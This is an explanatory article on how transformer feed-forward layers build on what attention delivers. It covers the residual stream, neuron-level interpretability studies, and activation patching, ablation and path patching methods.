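# How feed-forward layers in transformers build on what attention delivers

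## What do attention and feed-forward layers each do?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence as a list of vectors, one for each item, and passes the list through a stack of blocks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are most models that take both images and text. Each block contains an attention layer, which copies information from one place in the sequence to another, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each place separately. Papers often call the whole block a layer, so "layer 20" means both parts of the twentieth block.

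One view is that attention gathers information, and the feed-forward layers in later blocks use it to build the content a task needs. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of this claim about models that answer questions about photographs. They write that in the deeper layers, the feed-forward layers at the last token "progressively accumulate a cross-modal and task-relevant representation", where "cross-modal" means combined from image and text. Whether this is true depends on what a feed-forward layer can receive, which the architecture determines, and on what "accumulate" means, which is less obvious.

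### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position, and an embedding matrix gives each position a starting vector. Every attention layer and feed-forward layer then reads the vector at a position and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

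After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the finished vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token using only the vector at the last token of the prompt. If the answer depends on a name forty tokens back, or on one corner of a photograph, the model has to move that information to the last token's position.

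Writing h for the stream as it enters a block, the block computes

    h_mid  = h + Attn(norm(h))
    h_next = h_mid + FF(norm(h_mid))

where norm rescales each position's vector to a standard size. *MoRFI* (2026), a study of features in the residual stream, sets out the same two steps.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. At position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i (a mask hides the later ones) and outputs

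    head_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the normalised vector at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices that training has fixed. The sum over j is the part to notice, because nothing else in the block has one. The feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position's vector by itself, and so does the normalisation. Attention is therefore the only route between positions. Without it, the final vector would depend on the last token alone, however many feed-forward layers it passed through. Elhage and colleagues discuss the extreme case, a transformer with no blocks at all. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, so that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama".

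The second thing to get from the equations is what a feed-forward layer has to work with. Unrolling the additions for block number l gives, at any one position,

    h_mid = embedding
            + attention outputs of blocks 1 to l
            + feed-forward outputs of blocks 1 to l−1

The feed-forward layer in block 20 receives what attention has just delivered to its position, along with everything attention delivered there in the previous nineteen blocks. It also indirectly receives the work of earlier feed-forward layers at other positions, because attention carries vectors that those layers have already altered. The division between attention gathering information and feed-forward layers building on it is therefore not entirely clean.

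However, a feed-forward layer receives the sum of earlier outputs, not each output separately. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what they read. Many signals also have to overlap because the stream is narrow. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-block model, the hidden units in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. The unrolled sum therefore shows what a late feed-forward layer could use, but not which of those signals it uses.

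### Inside the feed-forward layer

The plain version has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

    FF(x) = act(x W_1) W_2

W_1 maps the vector to a larger number of hidden units, act sets negative values to zero (ReLU) or applies a smoother function (GELU), and W_2 maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden unit is a neuron, with an input pattern that activates it and a fixed vector that it adds when active.

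Current models mostly use a gated version, SwiGLU, which comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

    FF(x) = (Swish(x W) ⊗ x V) W_2

Here Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each neuron computes two values from the same input and multiplies them. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated layer still did slightly better at filling in missing text (a log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU; lower is better). Shazeer gives no explanation for the improvement and credits "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted the gated layer, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts.

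The multiplication lets a neuron respond to the combination of what attention delivered and what was already there. If the input is the sum of these two parts, the product of two readings contains terms in which one part multiplies the other. An attention head can do this only through its choice of weights. Once those are set, it outputs a weighted sum of the vectors it carries.

Feed-forward layers also hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues. If the residual stream has width d, attention has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters, while a plain feed-forward layer with 4d hidden units has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d² parameters, twice as many.

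Feed-forward layers hold a far larger share of the parameters in many recent models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. This design replaces the single feed-forward layer in a block with many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 128 experts per block, feed-forward layers hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters, or 98%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Attention has under 1%. But the router selects only four experts per token, so about 3.6 billion of the 5.13 billion parameters used for each token are feed-forward parameters, or 70%, which is close to the older share of two thirds.

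In a mixture-of-experts model, the router normally reads the residual stream, so attention's output can change which feed-forward weights process a vector as well as the vector itself. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an exception, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Its first few blocks choose experts by a fixed rule based only on the identity of the input token, so attention doesn't affect the choice in those blocks.

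### Designs that change the equations

Some models run the two halves of a block side by side:

    h_next = h + Attn(norm(h)) + FF(norm(h))

In a parallel block, the feed-forward layer reads h instead of h_mid, so it does not receive the output of attention in the same block. That output first reaches a feed-forward layer in the next block. This design is meant to increase speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites a 15% gain in throughput from an earlier project, with a similar training loss. Parallel blocks are common among the models that interpretability researchers often study, including GPT-J and the *Pythia* (2023) suite, and some later large models, such as *Command A* (2025), also use them.

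*Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) argues that the delay matters little, because attention's output in a single block is small compared with the residual stream it joins. This is a reasonable explanation of why parallel models train well, but it is less reliable as a guide to any particular answer, since a small vector can still carry the fact that the answer needs. However small attention's output is, a finding that a feed-forward layer processes what attention in its own block delivered cannot hold in GPT-J or Pythia.

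DeepSeek-V4 departs from the standard form in another way. It widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and updates them by

    X_next = B·X + C·F(A·X)

where F is the attention or feed-forward layer, A mixes the streams into one input, C spreads the output back over them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Earlier outputs no longer simply add up, because each later B remixes them. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams, and describes this mixing as near-identity, meaning that B leaves the streams almost as they were. If so, the plain sum is still a fair first approximation.

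### How an image gets in

A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder, which turns patches of a picture into vectors, to an ordinary language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that in Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network (the projector) merges each 2 × 2 group of patch vectors into one vector of the language model's width, called an image token. This token takes up a position in the sequence like any word, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) points out for the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, and the block equations apply to it unchanged. Feed-forward layers process image positions in every block, but only attention can carry image content to the words of the question and to the final position. Because of the mask, only positions that come after material from both the image and the question can hold content that combines the two.

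The other main design adds cross-attention layers, which let text positions attend directly to the image encoder's output, so the image takes up no positions in the sequence. The language model's feed-forward layers therefore receive image information only through what cross-attention adds to the residual stream at text positions.

Qwen3-VL uses a method called DeepStack. Besides supplying image tokens at the input, the model takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the stream at the image positions in the first three blocks. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the Granite models also add image features at several layers. At image positions in these models, new image content in the stream may therefore come from the added features rather than from attention or feed-forward layers.

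### What "accumulate" can mean

The claim that task-relevant content accumulates in later layers can mean three things. It can mean that the content is readable there, so a researcher can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to recover it from the vectors. It can mean that the model uses the content there, so altering it at that layer changes the answer. Or it can mean that the feed-forward layers wrote the content, so their output contains something their input did not. These claims need different experiments, and a result that establishes one can leave the others unproven.

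Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream tends to stay there, whether or not a later layer uses it, so we can expect some content to be readable but unused. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a clear example in tiny two-block models trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, yet erasing the directions they relied on had almost no effect on the task. But cutting the single attention link that carried the identity of the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

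In a larger example, Okamoto and Sarti (2026, *Encoded Early, Used Late*) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of research-planning conversations and used probes to detect how expert the partner seemed. The probes did best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against a chance level of 25%. But adding the difference between an expert's and a novice's activations at that layer had an effect of only 0.01 on a readout at the last layer, on a scale where 1 means the full difference reached the last layer. At layer 36 the effect was 0.86, though I would not rely too heavily on that number.

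The second figure deserves less weight than the first. The readout was a type of probe whose accuracy had fallen to near chance by layer 40, and a difference that enters the residual stream late has to pass through fewer layers that could erase it. The late changes did reach the output, though, and replaced about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens.

A model can also use information that probes read poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects affected the count, although probes could read it from them only poorly. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but changing the vectors had no effect. Sometimes information is easiest to read where it has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal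 Training* (2026) found that one direction in the stream of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B was perfectly readable at layer 5, where intervening on it also had the largest effect. But the probe worked across layers 0 to 15, so it could not have identified layer 5 by itself.

What can be read from a layer also depends on the readout method. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate linear correction for each layer before applying the unembedding. With this correction, the model's eventual next token was the top candidate about 20% of the time from the first layer on. Without it, the unembedding recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the network. A researcher using only the uncorrected readout would see content accumulate in the late layers, but part of what those layers do is convert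 existing content into a form the unembedding can read.

Showing that a feed-forward layer wrote something requires comparing its input with its output. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 blocks. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of recognisable features, and matched each feature in a block's output to its closest counterparts in the block's input, attention output and feed-forward output. A feature with a match in the feed-forward output but none in the block's input counts as new. New features became rarer after layer 18, and most features in the last blocks had carried over from earlier ones. This seems to be evidence against late accumulation, at least if accumulation means writing new features. However, the matching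 relies on how similar the features' directions are, and *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) challenges that method. It raises the possibility that a new feature may depend on an old feature and a feed-forward update occurring together, which pairwise matching could miss.

The experiment by Li and colleagues tests whether the model uses a component's output, although their sentence sounds like a claim about what the component writes. They added noise to an image, restored one component's output from a run on the clean image, and measured how much of the model's lost confidence in the right answer returned. When restoring a late feed-forward output brings the answer back, that output carries something the answer depends on. But restoring it would also bring the answer back if the layer had only amplified what attention had just delivered.

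## How does a feed-forward layer turn its input into new content?

A feed-forward layer can amplify what attention delivers, and it can also add content that its input did not contain. The nonlinear function between the layer's matrices makes this possible, and that function's effect is easiest to see one neuron at a time.

### A sum over neurons

Let k_i be the pattern that neuron i responds to and v_i the vector it adds. The plain feed-forward layer is then

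    FF(x) = Σ_i act(x · k_i) v_i

The dot product x · k_i is large when the input x and neuron i's pattern k_i point the same way. The activation function turns this dot product into a coefficient that multiplies the neuron's vector. The patterns and vectors are fixed after training, so only the coefficients change from one input to the next.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave this view its usual name by treating the patterns as keys and the vectors as values. It compares the layer with an earlier design, the neural memory, which has the same formula except that a softmax replaces the activation function. The softmax makes the coefficients add up to one, so a strong match with one key lowers the coefficients of the others. A feed-forward layer doesn't have this constraint, so any number of its neurons can be active on the same token. Attention also has keys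 and values, but it computes them from the text, while those of a feed-forward layer are part of the trained weights.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum with the bias terms that the short formula omits. One of them is a constant vector that the layer adds for every input, so in models with biases, a small part of the output does not depend on what attention delivered.

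In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated the vector each neuron adds as a change to the model's prediction. If a neuron has vector v and coefficient m, and u_w is the unembedding's vector for word w, the neuron adds m (v · u_w) to the logit of w, leaving aside later layers and the final normalisation. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, this multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by exp(m v · u_w), so a rise of 2 in the logit multiplies it by about 7.4. Geva and colleagues found that a single neuron's vector often promotes words that share a recognisable concept.

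The researchers then used the vectors to control GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and cut the toxicity of its text by almost 50%. This matters more than the word lists because it shows that the vectors affect what the model writes. A simple rule for stopping before the last layer also saved 20% of the computation on average, so the last layers added little for many tokens.

### A neuron that needs two inputs

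Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. By some middle layer, attention has written two values at the final position, subject = 1 (France) and relation = 1 (capital). In a vision-language model, the subject could come from a photograph and the relation from the question. A neuron in the feed-forward layer computes ReLU(subject + relation − 1.5) and adds twice the result along the direction for "Paris".

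| Subject | Relation | Neuron's activation | Added to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer direction was empty before the neuron fired, and it stays empty unless both inputs are present. No linear map can do this. A linear map of two inputs, even with a constant added, has the form f(s, r) = as + br + c, and for any choice of a, b and c

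    f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)

The table requires the left side to be 1 and the right side to be 0. Stacking linear maps doesn't help, since the result is another linear map. Adding up the outputs of attention heads whose weights are already set doesn't help either.

However, a model can often get the right answer without such a neuron. "France" could raise the score of everything French by 1, and "capital" could raise the score of every capital by 1. Paris would then get 2 and everything else at most 1. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that any neuron combined the subject with the relation.

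The toy neuron can also fire when the relation is missing. If attention writes only the subject, at double strength, the neuron computes ReLU(2 − 1.5) = 0.5, the same activation as when both are present. A gated neuron avoids this by multiplying its two readings. With Swish(subject) × relation, the activation is 0.73 when both readings are 1 and zero when either is missing, however strong the other is. But if both readings are −1, the product is positive again, at 0.27. A gated neuron therefore adds its vector when its readings have the same sign and subtracts it when their signs differ.

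*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a real neuron that does all of this. It sits in the final layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, and its output vector closely matches the unembedding's vector for "again". Both of its input patterns point in the opposite direction. When the residual stream already points towards "again", both readings are negative, their product is positive, and the neuron adds more of "again". The strongest cases occur where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". In 67.7% of activations, though, the gate reading is positive and the other is negative, so the neuron subtracts the "again" direction. The strongest of those cases usually come just before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

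When this neuron promotes "again", it amplifies a prediction already in the stream. A researcher who looked only at its output would see a late feed-forward neuron writing the correct answer, and could easily mistake it for the toy neuron, which writes an answer that was not yet in the stream.

### Promotion, suppression and confidence

Many late neurons have effects that are easy to describe in words. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues identified a small set of "universal" neurons in 2024, which recur in separately trained models. These neurons cluster in the middle and late layers, and each strongly affects a few words but has little effect on most of the vocabulary. A neuron promotes the words with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

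Some neurons also remove content from the residual stream. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found neurons that respond to particular tokens and promote likely continuations, while also erasing information about the token that triggered them. This makes sense because the model uses each position to predict the next token, and by then it largely no longer needs the current one. Other neurons they found respond mostly to where a token is in the text rather than to which token it is.

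A third kind of neuron changes the model's confidence without favouring any particular word. These neurons write in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, so they add almost nothing to any logit directly. But they lengthen the residual vector, and the normalisation just before the unembedding divides by that length, so all the logits shrink together. If the only two candidate words have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Doubling the vector's length turns the logits into 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. Researchers have retrained GPT-2 to run without normalisation layers, and in those versions the confidence neurons are inactive, as expected if they work through normalisation.

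Confidence neurons complicate any experiment that measures the probability of the right answer, including Li and colleagues' photograph experiment. If the right answer already has the highest logit, the output of a late feed-forward layer could restore some of its lost probability by rescaling the logits, without carrying any content from the image.

### Are neurons readable units?

If each neuron had one clear role, a researcher could interpret a feed-forward layer's output by listing the active neurons. For several years most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which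 learn a new set of units. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", they measured the gap between the logits of "are" and "is". They estimated each neuron's contribution to the gap, then held all but the top neurons at their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole gap, and holding only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many units.

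Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output vector instead of the activations of its hidden units. Using one standard method of estimating contributions, Arora and colleagues found that the output coordinates required circuits about 100 times larger. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons but not with output coordinates.

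Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for the same split on theoretical grounds. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a feed-forward output that is hard to interpret as a single vector may be easier to interpret as a sum of contributions from individual neurons.

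Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions, which fell into six groups. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

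The groups are roughly in order of depth. The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the neurons that promote naming a capital are in layers 17 to 23, and those for "Austin" are in the last two layers, 30 and 31. Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This fits the idea that later feed-forward layers turn delivered content into an answer, although the grouping relies on hand selection. The order is also imperfect, since one of the two "Texas" neurons is in layer 6 and the other in layer 21.

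### One role or several

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so adding the neuron's vector and subtracting it count as separate jobs. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

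Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that expanded to cover related text, but someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might count two.

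*NeuronScope* (2026) splits neurons more finely. It uses language-model agents to break a neuron's behaviour into conditions and clusters these by meaning, so a single neuron might have one cluster for causation and another for prepositions. The two approaches could give different numbers of roles for a neuron even if they describe all of its behaviour the same way.

A companion study to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several roles, including a Colorado neuron with a rare second role for tornadoes.

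They also tested whether short descriptions could predict what neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random, and a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best undo.

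Avrahamy and colleagues found more structure inside single neurons. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby directions that strongly affect a few words and barely affect the rest, without running the model on any text. It then masks those words and searches again, up to 50 times. They tested the directions for 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each direction, a language model wrote some texts that matched the direction's description and some that didn't, and the direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly.

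The pass rate was 71% in layer 18 of Llama and between 46% and 58% in the other layers. The best results with sparse autoencoders ranged from 34% to 49%, and chance was at most 25%. Removing one direction from a neuron's weights could also switch off one of the neuron's behaviours and leave the others intact. The neurons therefore contain separable parts, but ROTATE is designed to find separate parts, so its success doesn't show that the parts are unrelated.

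*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives the most relevant result on what a feed-forward layer writes. It separates what activates a neuron from what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which estimates a vector's usual effect on the final layer and converts that effect into words. They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

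One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but an automatic description of when it activates didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron whose inputs seem confusing may therefore still have a clear output, and the output is what matters for working out what a layer added.

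Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering models with the output vectors of selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons were less successful at detecting harmful text, where their input side matters. They generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

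### How many neurons a prediction needs

A layer's output could be too complicated to follow if thousands of neurons contributed to it, even if each neuron were readable. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 expert neurons in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so most neurons can apparently be ignored most of the time.

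inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by applying the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same happened in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), though by very different amounts.

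| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply also includes a recount for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. They reported that their rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but they left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including its neurons raises the figure to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. The reply does not include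 this check for the model from the original study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

These results concern how many neurons a model needs, so they don't test Cammarata's 90%, which is about what neurons mean. They also don't contradict the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because the two experiments used different tests. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and held every other neuron at its average. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model's predictions as a whole to stay almost as good. A researcher can reasonably hope to find the neurons behind one difference between two prompts, but a complete account of a late layer's output on a single token would have to include hundreds or thousands of neurons.

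### Facts spread over many neurons

Content would also be easier to follow through a model if neurons in different layers wrote in the same format. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A "John" written in a middle layer should therefore look much like a "John" written later, and the two can add up. Lombardo and colleagues could read little with the plain unembedding until the last phase of the network, but that may only be because the last layers convert the shared format into another one.

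Shone and Dunlap also traced how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which agrees with the older view that facts are spread across many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several interpretable paths. So a late neuron may be one of several supplying an answer even if switching that neuron off leaves the answer intact.

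## How do researchers test which layer matters?

Researchers test which parts of a model matter by changing something inside it while it runs and measuring how the output changes. Switching off a neuron to see whether the model depends on it is one of several such tests. The choice of test matters, because two tests of the same layer can give opposite results.

### Activation patching

Much of the evidence about which layers matter comes from activation patching, which some papers call causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model:

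1. In the clean run, the model gets the intact input, and the researcher saves its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets an input that lacks the key information, so its confidence in the right answer falls.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one internal vector with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

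*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves a vector from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and position to map where patching has an effect.

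Li and colleagues followed this procedure in their photograph experiment, restoring one component in one layer for one group of tokens at a time. They used 500 photographs, asked the model whether a particular object was in each, and scored each component by its recovery rate:

    recovery rate = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Here P is the probability of the right answer in each run. A rate of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a rate of 1 means that it brought back all the lost probability. Suppose the probability is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.30 in the corrupted run:

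| Restored component | P_patched | Calculation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention output | 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.5 |
| One feed-forward output | 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.3 |

The rate is unreliable when the corruption lowers the probability only slightly. If the probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, a chance change of 0.01 gives a rate of 0.5. When Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used much weaker noise in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became too small for them to tell which components mattered.

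### Why the rates need not add up to 1

Recovery rates are not shares of a total, so the table does not show that attention contributed 50%, the feed-forward layer 30%, and something else the remaining 20%. After a researcher restores an attention output, every later feed-forward layer at that position computes a new output from the restored vector. The 0.5 for attention therefore includes the effects of those new outputs. If the feed-forward layer in the table is one of those later layers, the two rates may count some of the same recovery twice.

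The rates can also miss a component the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next block fires when both words are present and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output fully restores the answer. The head therefore gets a rate of 0 and the neuron a rate of 1, although the circuit needs both.

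This circuit is a small example of a feed-forward layer building on what attention delivers, but patching makes the feed-forward layer look solely responsible for the result. In general, a late component's clean output already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so restoring that output can make up for an earlier component that is still corrupted.

If either of two components can produce the answer by itself, each gets a rate of 1, and the rates add up to 2. Restoring a component that works against the right answer can give a negative rate.

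### Restoring and removing

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted vector into the clean run. Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back when the rest of the input is corrupted. Removing it tests whether the model needs it when everything else is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and two simple circuits show why:

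| Circuit | Restore one input | Remove one input |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both inputs | No effect | Answer lost |
| Needs either input | Answer returns | No effect |

Removing the attention head from the Nobel circuit breaks the answer, so researchers can use removal to find the component they missed by restoring. But with removal they miss components that have a substitute, including when later layers make up for the loss (self-repair).

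Researchers can also remove a component, which is called ablation and doesn't require a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue that zero is an arbitrary value, because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Zero ablation gave noisy results on this task.

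"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. These inputs had the same structures as the original sentences, which each repeated a name, but used three unrelated names. The average therefore kept the grammar but lost the information about which name was repeated. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the fact that some name was repeated, which helps with the task. The information that mean ablation removes depends on which inputs are averaged.

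Ablation is also less specific than patching. A vector for "The Colosseum is in" may encode the landmark, the language of the sentence and that the sentence is about a location, and zeroing the vector removes all three. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching lets a researcher vary one at a time. Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the same sentence shows where it handles the language. However, patching doesn't reveal components that treat both prompts the same way.

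### Testing the routes between components

Patching a component changes the input to everything after it. To test a particular route, a researcher has to block or isolate it.

Attention knockout blocks attention from one group of positions to another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this by setting the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Stopping the final position from attending to the subject of the sentence cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops when they blocked it in the middle and upper layers.

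Unlike patching a hidden state, which shows where information is, this test shows where information moves. The test covers only the direct route from the subject to the final position, which can still get information about the subject from any other tokens that picked it up in earlier layers.

Path patching changes a component's output only as it reaches a chosen later component, and leaves other routes as they were. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network. To measure how head A affects component B in the original method, the researcher:

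1. runs the model on the original input and on a changed one, and saves the activations from both;
2. runs the original input again with A's output from the changed input and every other attention head frozen at its original value;
3. records what B computes in that run;
4. runs the original input a last time, with only B's value replaced by the recorded one.

This can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the answer only through B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and amplifies it.

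In step 2, Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but let the feed-forward layers recompute. Their figure for a head's direct effect on the output therefore includes anything the feed-forward layers did with that head's output. To separate the head's own effect from that of the feed-forward layers, a researcher would have to freeze those layers as well.

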